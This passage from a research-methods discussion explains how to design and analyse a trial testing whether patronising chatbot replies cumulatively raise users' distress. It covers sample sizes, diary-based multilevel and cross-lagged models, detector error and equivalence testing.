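Researchers planning this test have to use the sample size formula for a change in scores. *Comparing different ways of calculating sample size for two independent means* (Clifton, Birks and Clifton, 2018) shows with data from an earlier trial that the number of people needed depends on whether the outcome is a final score or a change. Walters and colleagues' formula for changes multiplies the sample size by 2 − 2ρ, which is 0.6 if scores in the two weeks correlate at 0.7. Detecting growth of 0.27 would then take about 130 people per group, and detecting growth of 0.10 would take about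 940.

### Analysing the daily data

The daily diaries can show how slights produce the difference between the groups. A multilevel model, which treats each person's days as belonging together, separates people who receive many slights from days with many slights:

D(i,t) = a(i) + g X(i) + b [x(i,t) − X(i)] + c [D(i,t−1) − M(i)] + e(i,t)

Here D(i,t) is person i's distress on day t, and x(i,t) is the number of slights in that day's log. X(i) is the person's average number of slights per day, and M(i) is their average distress. The term a(i) allows people's distress to differ for reasons unrelated to slights, and e(i,t) covers everything the model doesn't explain.

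In the earlier example of Ana and Ben, g is 0.8 per slight, because Ben averages five more slights a day than Ana and his distress is four points higher. But b is zero, because neither is more distressed on days with more slights than usual.

Researchers can test whether slights hurt more or less over time by adding the term s N(i,t) [x(i,t) − X(i)], where N(i,t) is the number of slights the person has received since the study began.

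| Coefficient | What a positive value means | What it indicates |
|---|---|---|
| g | People who get more slights are more distressed | A between-person difference, which loneliness or illness could explain |
| b | People are more distressed on days with more slights than usual | An immediate effect |
| c | Distress above a person's usual level is still partly there the next day | Carry-over, though slights add up only if b is positive too |
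| s | A slight hurts more after many others | Sensitisation (a negative value indicates habituation) |

Valentino and colleagues used a model of this kind, and their results show why the separation matters. They tested whether five features of family life, each described by the adolescent, the mother and the father, changed the link between discrimination and either negative emotion or anger. Several did when the researchers compared different adolescents. But when they looked at day-to-day changes within the same adolescent, only one of the 30 tests was significant, and chance alone would produce one or two.

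Their model did not include the previous day's distress, so it could not estimate how much distress carried over from one day to the next. It did include the day of the study and whether that day fell on a weekend. A study of chatbot slights should include both, because participants reported more discrimination early in the three weeks than later and were more likely to skip the diary on Fridays and Saturdays.

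Estimating s is harder than estimating b, because N can only rise. If participants get bored with the diary and give every question the same answer, slights will seem to hurt less over time. The four weeks after the rewriting stops are a better test. Both groups then receive their usual slights, but one group has just had eight weeks with far fewer. If recent slights make people more sensitive, the group that kept receiving them should react more strongly to each new one. If people get used to slights, the group that had fewer should react more strongly, because it will have become less used to them.

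### Why diaries can underestimate carry-over

Noise in people's answers makes distress seem to fade faster than it does. If only 70% of the day-to-day variation in a mood score is real, a carry-over (c) of 0.9 will look like 0.63. The steady level of distress from a daily slight is proportional to 1/(1 − c), so a study would estimate that distress builds up to 2.7 times the immediate effect of one slight when it actually builds up to 10 times.

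Researchers can correct for this by also comparing measurements taken two days apart. In this example, distress correlates at 0.63 from one day to the next and at 0.567 over two days. Noise lowers both correlations by the same proportion, so dividing 0.567 by 0.63 recovers the true carry-over of 0.9.

Short diaries add another bias, which makes carry-over look smaller than it is. A few bad days in a row raise the person's average, so those days look less unusual than they were. With 14 days of diaries, about the average that Valentino's participants completed, a true carry-over of 0.3 would be estimated at about 0.2, and with 56 days at about 0.28.

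A study needs few people to detect the immediate effect. The number of completed diary days required is roughly 7.85 times the within-person variance in distress, divided by b² times the variance in daily slights, where b is the distress each slight adds. In Valentino's data, 36% of the variation in distress is within-person. If people receive about one slight a day and each adds 0.05, the study needs about 1,130 diary days. Valentino's participants completed 68% of their diaries. At that rate, each person would complete about 38 of 56 diaries, so about 30 people would be enough. If people received one slight every five days, the study would need about 150 people.

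These are minimum figures because they are calculated as if a slight hurts everyone equally and each day provides new information. They also apply only to detecting a link, not to finding its cause.

### Cross-lagged models

Studies that survey people every few months often use the random-intercept cross-lagged panel model, which Lavner's team used in a study that followed Black children for years. The random intercepts represent each person's usual levels of slights and distress. Researchers use the model to test whether a rise above someone's usual level of slights predicts a later rise in distress, after adjusting for earlier distress, and whether the reverse is true.

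This model has the advantage of removing stable differences between people, including ones nobody measured. *Changes in Size and Interpretation of Parameter Estimates in Within-Person Models* adds that the influence of these differences must also be constant over time. The model would remove the influence of Ben's loneliness if that influence were the same at every survey, but not if loneliness made him more miserable each winter.

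The model needs at least three surveys, and it can't account for other causes that change over time, as *Questionable prospective effect of perfectionism on depression* points out. *Inconclusive effects between executive functions and symptoms of psychiatric disorders* explains that if such a cause is a lasting but temporary condition that affects both of the things being measured, the model's results tend to show that one predicts the other even when neither affects the other.

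A three-month flare-up of arthritis could distort the model's results in this way if it both lowered a user's mood and prompted questions that attract patronising replies. The model's estimates can also be unstable with small samples and fewer than four surveys, according to *Problematic smartphone use and academic procrastination over an academic year*, a 2026 study that used four.

The gap between surveys also affects the result. If 90% of distress carries over each day, 48% of it remains after a week and only 4% after 30 days. A study with monthly surveys could therefore find almost no lasting effect of a slight, even if slights were adding up from day to day. For these reasons, the cross-lagged model is a fallback for studies that can't assign people at random. In a trial, it shouldn't replace the comparison between groups.

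### What miscounted slights do to the estimate

Random errors in measuring exposure make its effect look smaller. The daily discrimination scale that Valentino and colleagues used had a Cronbach's alpha of 0.69, which suggests that about 31% of the variation in daily scores was random error. A true effect of 0.05 per slight would then be estimated at about 0.035.

The errors are much worse if researchers count slights with software and don't check the results. For the detector in the earlier example, 13.9% of flagged replies and 0.2% of unflagged ones were slights. Flagged replies contain, on average, 0.137 more slights than unflagged ones, so the estimated effect is 0.137 times the true effect, and a slight that adds 0.05 would seem to add 0.007.

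False alarms cause nearly all of this shrinkage. If people read every flagged reply and discard the harmless ones, the estimate returns to almost exactly 0.05, even though the detector still misses a fifth of the slights. The missed slights make the estimate less precise but barely bias it, provided the detector misses them at random.

The main comparison in a trial doesn't depend on these counts, because researchers know which group each person was in. But the software can't remove slights it fails to recognise. If a trial removes 80% of slights and finds a difference of 0.40, removing them all would probably produce a difference of about 0.50, assuming the harm is proportional to the number of slights.

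### How small is too small to matter?

A trial can show that any effect of slights is too small to matter, though it can't prove that there is no effect at all. Researchers first have to use their own judgment to decide how large an effect would matter. In the shoulder trial, researchers treated a difference of 10 points on a 100-point scale of pain and disability as the smallest worth having. That standard suits a treatment that takes effort from patients and staff, but it would be too high for rewording a chatbot's replies, which requires nothing of users.

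One way to choose a limit is to work out how many people a given effect would push into serious distress. Suppose 10% of users score above a clinical threshold. If slights raise everyone's distress by 0.10 standard deviations, 11.9% will score above it, which is 19 more people in every 1,000. With an increase of 0.20, the figure would be 40. Few people would notice a change of 0.10 in themselves, but it seems worth preventing in a product with hundreds of millions of users. A limit of 0.10 is therefore defensible, though disabled advisers should help set it and might reasonably want a lower one.

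An equivalence test then checks whether the effect lies between the limits of −0.10 and 0.10. Researchers run two tests, one to reject an effect of 0.10 or more and one to reject an effect of −0.10 or less. If they can reject both at the 5% level, the 90% confidence interval lies entirely within the limits.

Suppose slights raised distress by 0.02 standard deviations in each of two trials, and both analyses adjust for starting scores that correlate with the final ones at 0.7. The first trial has 200 people per group, so its 90% interval runs from −0.10 to 0.14 and an effect big enough to matter is still possible. The second has 874 per group, and its interval of −0.04 to 0.08 rules out an effect that large. Neither result is statistically significant, but only the second is evidence that slights do little harm.

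If slights truly have no effect, a trial needs about 874 people per group to finish for an 80% chance of passing this test, which means recruiting about 1,250 per group. This is slightly more than the trial would need to detect an effect of 0.10.

Kirk's trial shows that such precision is possible. Its 95% interval for the effect of a warmer chatbot on emotional health ran from −0.05 to 0.05, well within these limits. For social health, the estimate was 0.04 (95% interval −0.02 to 0.10), so the trial only just excluded an effect that might matter. Neither comparison is a strict equivalence test, because the researchers hadn't set these limits beforehand.

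Passing the test also doesn't rule out that a small group of users is badly affected. Researchers should plan a separate analysis of the participants who received the most slights in the baseline week, though this analysis will be less precise.

### Deciding what the results will mean

Researchers can easily come up with an explanation for any result once they have seen it, so they should publish their rules for interpreting the results before collecting data. In the table, a positive difference means that people who kept receiving slights were more distressed.

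| Conclusion | Difference in week eight | Change since week one | Daily effect (b) | After the rewriting stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm accumulates | 95% interval above zero | Grows | Positive | Closes over days or weeks |
| Passing annoyance | 90% interval within ±0.10 | No growth | Positive | Gone within a day |
| No harm large enough to matter | 90% interval within ±0.10 | No growth | Close to zero | No difference to close |
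| No conclusion | Interval includes both zero and values above 0.10 | Any | Any | Any |

Kirk and colleagues found something like the second pattern for warmth. People felt about 2.5 percentage points better right after talking to a warm chatbot than after talking to a cold one, and this advantage shrank over the month. The chatbot's warmth made no detectable difference to their emotional health at the end of the month. If slights work the same way, users will be annoyed many times without becoming more distressed overall.

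Some results would not match any single row. The difference might be large in week one, stay the same for two months and disappear as soon as the rewriting stops. This harm would not be cumulative, but a company should still act on it. A very large trial might instead find a growing difference whose whole interval lay between 0.01 and 0.08. The harm would then be cumulative but, by the researchers' own standard, too small to matter in the first eight weeks. A longer trial would be needed to show whether it kept growing.

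The gap between the groups could also widen without any carry-over. People who get respectful replies might start using their chatbots more, which would give the software more slights to remove each week. The logs would show whether this had happened. A slow closing of the gap after week eight is harder to explain this way, so the rules should require both the widening and the slow closing before anyone concludes that harm accumulates.

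Finally, the rules should cover trials in which the software removes too few slights. If it was meant to remove 45 per person and removed nine, the result belongs in the last row of the table, however narrow the confidence interval.
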